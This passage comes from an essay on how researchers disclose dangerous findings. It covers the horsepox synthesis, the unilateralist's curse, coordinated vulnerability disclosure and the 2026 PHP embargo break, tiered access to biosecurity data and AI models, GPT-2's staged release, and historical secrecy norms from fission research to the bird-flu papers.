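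Two leading journals had rejected the paper by the end of that August. NPR reports that at least one journal that rejected it mentioned biosecurity concerns. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) predicted that the work would most likely be published anyway. The university's lawyers checked that publication would be legal, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the manuscript at the team's request.

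A third journal, *PLOS One*, sent the paper to its committee on dual-use research. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well and sat on a WHO committee with him. He and about six other members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks, without consulting outside security experts, and agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and others wrote to the journal to object. Another letter asked the journal to hold back some details until others had discussed them. One committee member saw the letters only a few days before publication and said that they wouldn't have changed his mind. The paper appeared on 19 January 2018.

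Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, replied that capable scientists could already find the necessary knowledge in published work, and that using it still took rare skill and equipment. They argued that similar tools might lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments, and that governments should control dangerous viruses instead of trying to hold back the technology. Evans also had a political motive. He told Kushner (2019), in *A Pox on Us All*, that nobody would act on the danger while people still debated whether such a synthesis was possible. But he admitted that letting people know it can be done makes it more accessible. He had created this idea hazard before any journal accepted the paper.

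### Was it the curse?

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagines 100 scientists who each consider, in good faith, whether making the virus would benefit humanity. It stays unmade only if all 100 decide against making it. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quotes this argument and concludes that the American rules leave such decisions to "the most extreme outlier".

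In the model, a release is a mistake only if its true value is negative, and experts still disagreed about whether it was negative in the horsepox case. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) that the research was "all risk and no reward", partly because the United States already stockpiled a safer smallpox vaccine. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it.

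It is also unclear whether anyone resembled Lewis's other 99 scientists. The curse requires people who could have made the virus but chose not to because they thought it would do harm. Other virologists may simply have lacked the money or the interest. The common good was also not the only consideration. An approved vaccine could have earned Tonix a government voucher that it could sell for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans, a consultant to the company, said he gained nothing personally from the sale of a vaccine. But the model leaves out self-interest, and a commercial incentive could explain the project without the curse.

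The curse explains the paper's publication better than it explains the experiment. Several journals considered the same manuscript separately, and one acceptance was enough. If each of three journals has a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, an author who tries them in turn has about a 40% chance of publishing it. Even for publication, the evidence is incomplete, because journals reject papers for many reasons.

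The history does show that a project can collect many approvals without people who know about vaccines, smallpox and security meeting before the experiment to decide whether it should happen. Lentzos wants such decisions to be collective, which follows from the argument about the curse. That argument doesn't support her further demand that scientists, funders and publishers prove that research is not dangerous. Nobody can prove that, and if any remaining doubt could stop a project, review would suppress useful research in the way the table describes.

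### Asking a few people first

Critch suggested a simpler precaution in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). Before blogging about a potentially dangerous idea, a researcher should find three people they trust to reason well about human extinction, and ask them to think about the consequences and about whom to tell next. The group should then grow slowly, much as a software company gives a new feature to a few users before releasing it to everyone, until the idea turns out to be harmless or the group has worked out what to do about it. Esvelt followed roughly this process with mirror bacteria.

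Critch wanted people to ask friends to examine even ideas that are probably safe. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, he said, there is "a good chance" that someone will. If the risks are independent, that chance is about 63%. People may be bad at recognising a 1% risk, but if the true figure were a tenth as large, the total would still be about 10%. The precaution takes little work relative to that risk. If all 100 people asked three friends to spend three days each on the problem, it would take 900 days, or about four working years.

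Consultation also helps when people with the same result don't know about one another. Suppose that each of the five researchers in the earlier example asks three advisers before releasing the harmful result, and goes ahead only if at least two of them agree. The chance that anyone releases it falls from 58% to about 5%. But this calculation too assumes that everyone's errors are independent. If the advisers are friends who always make the same mistakes as the researcher, the chance remains 58%.

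So it matters who counts as trusted. A unanimous vote by six or seven people from one small field is weaker evidence than it looks. The *PLOS One* committee had the right scientific expertise, but McFadden said that everyone in the poxvirus community "pretty much knows everyone else". Arturo Casadevall, who edits the journal *mBio*, told NPR that editors who understand the science still can't judge how others might misapply it.

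*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post that rejects most of this advice, objects to trusted circles because a secret shared by a few people will eventually get out, and until then only gives them an advantage over everyone else. It therefore recommends that anyone who knows that someone else holds a dangerous secret go through a responsible disclosure process with the government and then tell the world. This goes too far, because even a temporary secret can give defenders time to prepare, as it does with software flaws. Still, every new adviser is another person who might leak the secret, and anyone who stands to profit from it or from publishing it is a poor choice of adviser.

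A virologist with a worrying result would do better to consult three advisers with different perspectives than three friends. The advisers might be a virologist at a rival institution, a specialist in biological security, and someone who usually argues for openness. The virologist should agree in advance to follow the majority, because if each adviser had a veto, at least one would block a useful result about 40% of the time.

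## Sharing with some people and not others

A researcher with a worrying result usually has options between publishing all of it and publishing nothing. These forms of partial disclosure protect different things and fail in different ways.

*Redaction* removes part of a result for every reader, usually the part that would help someone use it. Google's team redacted its quantum circuits, and in 2011 American advisers asked for redactions in two papers on bird flu. Redaction works only until someone else works out the missing part. In 2004 the security researcher Stefan Esser described a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, but withheld his exploit, the program that used the flaw to break in, because he thought the flaw was too serious. Two companies that sold exploits eventually built their own, according to the security firm Calif's *php2shell* (2026). Redaction also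 makes the result harder for honest readers to check.

*Delay* means withholding the whole result for a while and then releasing it to everyone. This protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence and no attacker finds the same thing in the meantime.

In a *staged release*, developers put out a weaker version first and watch how people use it before they release a stronger one. This lets them stop partway, but they can't take back a version they have already released, and they learn little from watching if misuse is hard to see.

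*Access for vetted users* gives the full result to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. This lets research continue and other experts test the findings. But an approved user may leak the material, and the check may exclude people with good reasons to see it.

A *private warning* goes to the people who can remove the danger, and protects everyone else while the recipients work on a fix. It fails if they ignore it or accidentally reveal it, or if nobody can fix the problem.

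### How computer security discloses a flaw

Computer security combines a private warning with a delay, in a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder writes privately to the people who maintain the software and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is. They and the finder settle on a date for making it public.
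3. The maintainers write a patch and reserve a CVE number, the flaw's entry in a public catalogue.
4. If other companies distribute the software, the maintainers send them the patch under an embargo, which is a promise to keep quiet until an agreed time.
5. On the day, everyone releases the patch and a warning together. The finder often publishes a full technical account then or a few weeks later.

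The finder normally sets a deadline as well. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives maintainers 90 days to release a patch. If they do, the team waits up to another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If they don't, the team publishes the details when the 90 days are up.

Without a deadline, a company can leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely, because repairs cost money and customers can't see what is wrong. Attackers may also have found the flaw before the researcher did, in which case every extra week of silence protects them. Attackers appear to have been using a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, from 23 February 2026, but the company released no patch until 28 April. webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) puts the researcher's private report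 in mid-April and concludes that criminals had probably found the flaw weeks or months earlier.

A deadline can also do harm, because if it passes without a patch, publishing the flaw exposes the company's customers, who had no say in the delay. Threatening to publish is worthwhile only if companies usually respond by releasing a patch.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In 2024, while fixing a problem that outside auditors had reported, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of another flaw in how PHP manages memory. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and each proposed fix risked breaking other people's software or creating new weaknesses. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation calls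 this a structural failure and says the team is moving towards majority decisions. No outsider had set a deadline, because the people responsible for fixing the flaw had found it themselves.

AI made it urgent to fix the flaw. On 11 August 2026 Calif, which was auditing PHP, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and within two weeks the security company Wiz found another way to exploit it. The patch came out 71 days after the first reports, within the customary 90 days.

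By then, close to 100 vendors were preparing for the release, so a leak was likely. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that Chainguard found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives this account and the Foundation's reply. If Lorenc is right, a capable team needed little more than the program's name to find the flaw.

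On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. A forum user broke the embargo without knowing there was one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies spread after the company deleted it, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but could not publish it immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

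Chainguard released its repaired version about six hours before everyone else, so attackers could take it apart to find the flaw while other users were still waiting for a fix. Lorenc said Chainguard went early because it had found the flaw with little effort, much was already public, and other vendors had reported attacks. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, replied that the vendors had seen people trying to exploit the flaw but had not confirmed any successes. Barnes sides with the Foundation because someone is always trying to exploit flaws, so an embargo that ended with every attempt would never hold.

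This looks like the unilateralist's curse. Many organisations held the patch, and the one that had lost the most confidence in secrecy acted alone. But Adermann's reply addresses only the claim about attacks. If a basic prompt was enough to find the flaw, keeping it secret was already much less useful than the other vendors thought. If Chainguard made a mistake, it was acting on this without first persuading the people who ran the embargo.

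By 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack using the PHP2Shell bug, although the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Many people had expected attackers with AI to build working exploits faster than website owners could install the patch, but most of the exploits in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to experts cited in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026).

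One researcher recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers that he had set up to be easy to attack. But nobody had reported widespread exploitation by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, a running count by a company that monitors attacks, listed two successes against its own decoys in about 209,000 attempts.

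The embargo helped, because it gave the largest web hosts time to prepare. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also credits luck, since the two flaws were hard to exploit. AI had cut the search for the flaw to an evening, but building an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers took much longer. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built one and kept it private. A leak about a flaw that was easier to exploit could have done much more harm. When WordPress, a popular program for building websites, patched a critical flaw in July, attackers were active within hours, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

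It is also too early to call the alarm an overreaction, a possibility that Irei (2026) raised in *PHP2Shell postmortem* in December. Some sites escaped break-ins because their owners had rushed to patch them or taken them offline.

### When nobody can issue a patch

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, compared the habits of computer security and biosecurity researchers in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Computer-security researchers break into systems in order to fix them, publish tools that find flaws automatically, and explain their methods in detail so that others can find more flaws. If someone tells them they don't need to know something, they try to find out. Kaufman thinks these habits have done computing a lot of good but would be dangerous in biology.

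He asks readers to imagine that the famous computer worms never happened and that computer security never developed as a field. In that world, driverless cars and robot surgeons are as insecure as the earliest email software, and nobody remembers how any of it works. Nothing terrible has happened, because the few people who could cause havoc have better things to do. Someone who brought modern computer-security habits into that world and began publishing attacks would cause a disaster.

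Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Kaufman attributes the difference to software being much easier to repair. In biology, he writes, "there is no vendor", so for most findings a 90-day deadline would put pressure on nobody, and publishing when it expired would reveal the danger without bringing a defence any closer.

The argument is sound, but the difference between the fields is less sharp than it implies. The PHP project no longer fixes versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites estimates that at least 758,000 internet addresses were running such versions and that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. People running those old versions effectively had no vendor either. Some weaknesses in biology also do have a vendor. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences, and the software's developers can update it.

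*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, described a weakness in biosecurity screening software. Other scientists needed the data to check and extend the work, but some of the data and code could have helped someone evade screening. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

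IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from summaries that pose little risk up to working software. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The arrangement also includes plans to release material once it is no longer dangerous and to have another organisation take over if IBBIS closes.

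Often nobody is responsible for reviewing a redaction later, and these last provisions correct that. The botulinum researchers withheld a sequence that turned out to be less dangerous than they feared. Under this kind of arrangement, another laboratory could have requested the sequence and tested the existing antitoxin against it, and the custodian could then have released the sequence. The arrangement still relies on approved users to keep the agreement. IBBIS can refuse later requests from someone who breaks it, but it can't recover a file that the person has already copied.

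Developers of AI models that have learned biology from millions of papers also have to decide which questions the models should answer, and for whom. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of restriction. Models would refuse a very narrow set of topics that could lead to catastrophe, such as how to get round the screening of DNA orders. They would discuss general methods of engineering viruses only with verified scientists. They would answer everything else, including basic questions about risky subjects. The team wrote 542 test questions so that developers can check what their models answer and refuse at each level.

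The scheme depends on developers setting similar limits. A user refused by one model can try another, or combine partial answers from several. Common rules would make this harder for users of the participating companies' models, but not for anyone running a capable model on their own computer.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

OpenAI tried a staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. The company published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It also called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

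Many AI researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Critics also pointed out that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an existing design, trained on more text, so anyone with enough computing power could build a similar model.

OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University graduates, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000, and argued that because others could easily do the same, it was better to let defenders study such a model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to release the result. After talking to people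 at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided against it because he thought researchers should practise caution before the stakes were high. He later co-founded Conjecture, whose internal infohazard policy follows similar reasoning.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes how academic partners with early access had examined how convincing the text was and whether extremists could adapt the model. In one survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model added little to the danger. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and a detection program could recognise the full model's text about 95% of the time.

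The critics were right that GPT-2 did little harm. But the absence of visible misuse was weak evidence of that, since people can't easily tell which program wrote a convincing fake news story. The survey was more useful, because it measured what each extra stage would add. As Leahy argued, the nine months also let researchers practise on a model whose release could not do much damage. They learned that a staged release can last only until someone else reaches the next stage. With GPT-2, two recent graduates did so in six months.

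### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model that could do more immediate damage. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. This combined vetted access with delay, on the theory that defenders should have the tool before attackers.

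In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This matters for Glasswing because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. A large improvement in exploiting flaws is a good reason to restrict access, but it helps defenders less, except by showing them which flaws to repair first.

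On 9 June, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The company was now restricting requests rather than users. This gave far more people access, but it relied on software to distinguish defenders' questions from attackers' questions, which can be identical.

Two months is very little time to repair the world's software, as PHP shows. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. The Foundation credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the memory flaw was. Even a perfect scan would have left the hardest part to a small team that had known of the problem since 2024 but had not agreed on a fix. Between the start of July and mid-October,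 the team also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A head start helps defenders much more if it comes with money for people to write patches.

### Who is left out

Sharing research with only some people requires someone to choose them, and the easiest thing to check is where they work. An employer can confirm a researcher's identity, supervise the work and punish misconduct. Independent researchers, students between posts and people at little-known universities have more trouble proving who they are.

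A researcher's affiliation is a poor guide to their intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Some scientists still doubt that conclusion, but if it is right, the sender would have passed any check on affiliation.

Malicious applicants are also rare, so most of the people turned away by even a fairly good check are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and five of them mean harm. A check that rejects four of those five and a fifth of the honest applicants turns away 1,999 honest people to stop four malicious ones. That may be justified for instructions that could start a pandemic, but it would be absurd for ordinary virology, which is a reason to keep the most restricted tier as small as Marshall and colleagues propose.

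Exclusion by country is harder to justify for defensive work. In some countries, reviewers may be unable to confirm a stranger's identity or enforce an agreement, and a few governments may want the material for weapons. But diseases cross borders, and a laboratory that can't get the data can't use it to improve its defences. Its researchers may also conclude that the rules exist to protect richer countries' lead. A government with a weapons programme can probably hire people to rediscover what it can't obtain, so excluding the country is likely to hinder its hospitals and universities more than its army.

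Who gets protection first can also depend on who pays. When WordPress released its July patch, Wordfence gave its paying customers extra protection the same day and scheduled it for free users 30 days later. Free users could still install the patch itself, but those who were slow to do so lacked the extra protection during the weeks when they most needed it.

The PHP embargo followed a better principle. It gave early notice to the companies that ran the most servers, because they could protect the most people, and then offered the patch to everybody at the same time. A small hosting firm had to wait, but its customers were safer because the flaw was kept secret until then. Project Glasswing's organisations could make a similar case if their software is widely used. The argument doesn't cover a hospital that writes its own software and has nobody to look for flaws in it.

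A custodian of biological data could judge applicants on the work they propose and who will supervise it, treating affiliation as only one kind of evidence. Applicants without an employer could ask two established scientists to vouch for them. The custodian could also keep the data on its own computers, run approved analyses there and send back only the results, so it would need to trust applicants less.

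## How disclosure norms come into being

A custodian that can refuse strangers' requests for dangerous data still can't make a laboratory hand the data over. Where no law or employer requires the laboratory to do so, its decision depends on what researchers in the field expect of one another.

### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and when it applies, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough of the others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of the others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might punish a breach, with anything from gossip to ostracism.

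A norm, unlike other reasons for withholding research, depends on what colleagues do. If researchers learn that all their colleagues have begun publishing a kind of result they had all been withholding, those who were following a norm no longer have a reason to hold back. Those acting from personal habit or moral conviction keep withholding it. Those obeying a law still risk a fine or prison if they publish, and those obeying an employer's rule, such as Conjecture's infohazard policy, could still lose their jobs.

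Under this definition, a norm can exist while nobody follows it, because everyone may be waiting for others to follow it first. This is a particular danger with norms against sharing research, because compliance is hard to observe. Bicchieri points out that when people don't do something forbidden, an observer can't tell whether the prohibition is the reason. A paper might not appear because researchers withheld it, because the experiment failed or because nobody was interested, so researchers get little evidence that their colleagues are holding back.

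Bicchieri thinks people need norms where their interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Suppose two laboratories have the same dangerous result. In this invented example, each scores 3 if both keep quiet and 1 if both publish. If only one publishes, it gets the credit and scores 4, while the other scores 0. Whatever the other does, each laboratory scores higher by publishing, so both publish and score 1 when they could have had 3.

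Now suppose that a laboratory that breaks a shared silence loses 2 points because others respect it less. Publishing alone then scores only 2, so a laboratory should keep quiet if it expects the other to keep quiet, but it should still publish if it expects the other to publish. If p is the probability that the other keeps quiet, silence scores 3p on average and publishing scores 2p + (1 − p), so silence is better only when p is above one half.

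Silence is harder to sustain in a larger group, because one publication ends it for everybody. If five other laboratories decide independently, each must be at least 87% likely to keep quiet for silence to be the better choice. With fifty others, the figure is 98.6%.

### Fission, 1939 to 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could start, and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep further results from Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

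Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes telling Joliot that nothing should be published if fission released neutrons. The letter was more tentative. Szilard explained that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about the same research without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its discovery that fission did release neutrons.

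The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper reached New York, he thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, and the possibility of a chain reaction depended on that number.

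At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

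Joliot's team called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, since the American press had already reported similar work from Washington. The Washington group had in fact found only a harmless side effect. Szilard explained this, but Joliot still decided to publish. He believed in open science, and his team needed to be first in order to attract money for nuclear power. The team also couldn't believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement when, as far as it knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics were promoting it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's explanation is more convincing because it draws on the cables and the French team's recollections.

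Many of these physicists would have kept quiet if they had trusted the others to do the same. Fermi was willing to go along with a majority. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's allies, told a British colleague that American physicists were willing to cooperate but knew they could lose out if others published. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it. Fermi did write to Joliot, but his letter gave the French good reason to expect him to publish.

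On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. Weart says that Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success". That seems overstated, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves. The agreement would probably have delayed them by months rather than years.

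When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. He also asked a government committee to compensate young physicists who gave up publications, but the committee did very little. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

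In June, two Berkeley physicists published an essential step towards making plutonium, without noticing its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then, many physicists evidently expected others to withhold such results.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned that expectation into a procedure. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send the subcommittee any paper on fission. Its members approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers instead. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Within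 weeks, Breit's group controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

Breit's promise about dates protected authors' priority, as Szilard's plan would have done. In the invented game, a dated manuscript might be worth half a point to a silent laboratory when someone else publishes first. A laboratory facing five others would then need to be 80% confident that each will stay silent, rather than 87%, before staying silent itself. Breit also made it easier for physicists to trust one another, because an author whose paper he held back couldn't do what the horsepox team later did and take it to another American journal.

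At least one of the withheld results may have mattered. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded him to agree. German physicists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon in favour of a rare material they never had enough of. The restrictions also visibly reduced publication. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

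### Asilomar, 1974 to 1975

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. Paul Berg, who had already postponed an experiment of this kind, led the Academy's committee. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

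"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in 1974, did not ask anyone to withhold results. Its signatories were worried about the experiments themselves, because a modified bacterium might escape and make people ill. The organisers of the conference that followed, at Asilomar in 1975, kept biological warfare off the agenda.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Lawyers warned them that they might be liable for accidents. The attendees agreed to replace the pause with a rule that riskier experiments needed stronger containment, and to rule out a few experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded.

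Scientists appear to have observed the pause, although nobody inspected their laboratories. It lasted only seven months, and the letter specified which experiments to pause. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose teams had developed the technique and had the most to gain from continuing. Their signatures were a clearer sign that rivals would stop than any Joliot had received.

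A pause on experiments is also easier to maintain than silence about results. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would get no credit until publishing it, which would expose the breach. A physicist who broke the silence about fission would get the credit at once and leave the others with less to keep secret. So Asilomar's success is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop risky work, but weaker evidence that they can agree to keep quiet about its results.

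Later groups have borrowed its methods and even its location, where scientists worried about mirror bacteria met in 2025.

### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin reported versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended withholding key details, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

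In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind. They extended it, and it lasted about a year. Like the pause before Asilomar, it had the support of the people most likely to gain an advantage by continuing.

Redaction had less support. Nobody had a working system for giving the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data, and most attendees favoured publishing the papers in full. The authors then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

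The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near future, because the mutations didn't seem to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be hiding useful information.

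The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's modified virus seemed as dangerous as the strain it came from and that someone could soon misuse the paper. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help much with surveillance, since wild viruses might evolve differently and existing systems were too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, as "delighted". The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

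The board reversed its recommendation after reviewing revised papers and new evidence, so its first recommendation may still have been right. But the reversal left other researchers with little idea of what to expect next time, since experts who had read the same manuscript disagreed about whether it was dangerous. The board concluded that the manuscript stage was too late to start looking for such problems. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy for screening, from the outset, the research it funded, so a government rule did part of what a norm might have done.

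### What researchers say they would accept

A 2007 survey had already given some idea of what American biologists would accept. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) describes the survey, which invited 10,000 life scientists who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Of these, 1,570 (15.7%) completed the questionnaire. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* gives the detailed figures.

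| Proposal | Share of respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers should make the first assessment of their own work | almost 90% |
| Scientific societies should have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82% |
| Journals should have policies on publishing it | 57% |
| Scientists should take an oath | just under 40% |
| The federal government should increase its oversight | 26% |

Respondents liked measures that scientists would run themselves, but none of seven specific restrictions, which included limits on publication, had majority support. Two-thirds didn't know whether any professional society they belonged to had a code covering dual-use research. Of those who thought one did, 85 named the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had no code of conduct for its members.

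Because they were worried about bioterrorism, 260 scientists, or 15% of those who answered the question, had already changed how they did or discussed their research. The most common change was limiting conversations about their work (9%). Only 2% had altered a manuscript, and 1% had decided not to submit one. Among those who considered their current work dual-use, 38% had made some change.

Other people had little idea that this was happening. At a biosecurity conference in Budapest in 2008, somebody asked the audience to guess, by a show of hands, how many American life scientists had taken such precautions. Of the 59 people who answered, 43 guessed fewer than ten, and only one guessed more than 250. Yet the survey alone had found 260. Scientists worried about bioterrorism may have been more likely to reply to the survey, but that can't explain the gap, because 260 is a count of actual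 respondents.

So a fair number of biologists were holding back without others noticing. In Bicchieri's terms, they had grounds for an empirical expectation, the belief that others follow the norm, but didn't know it. A scientific society could strengthen the norm just by telling its members how many of their colleagues already follow it.

Machine-learning researchers were also open to some restraint. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. Those who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree.

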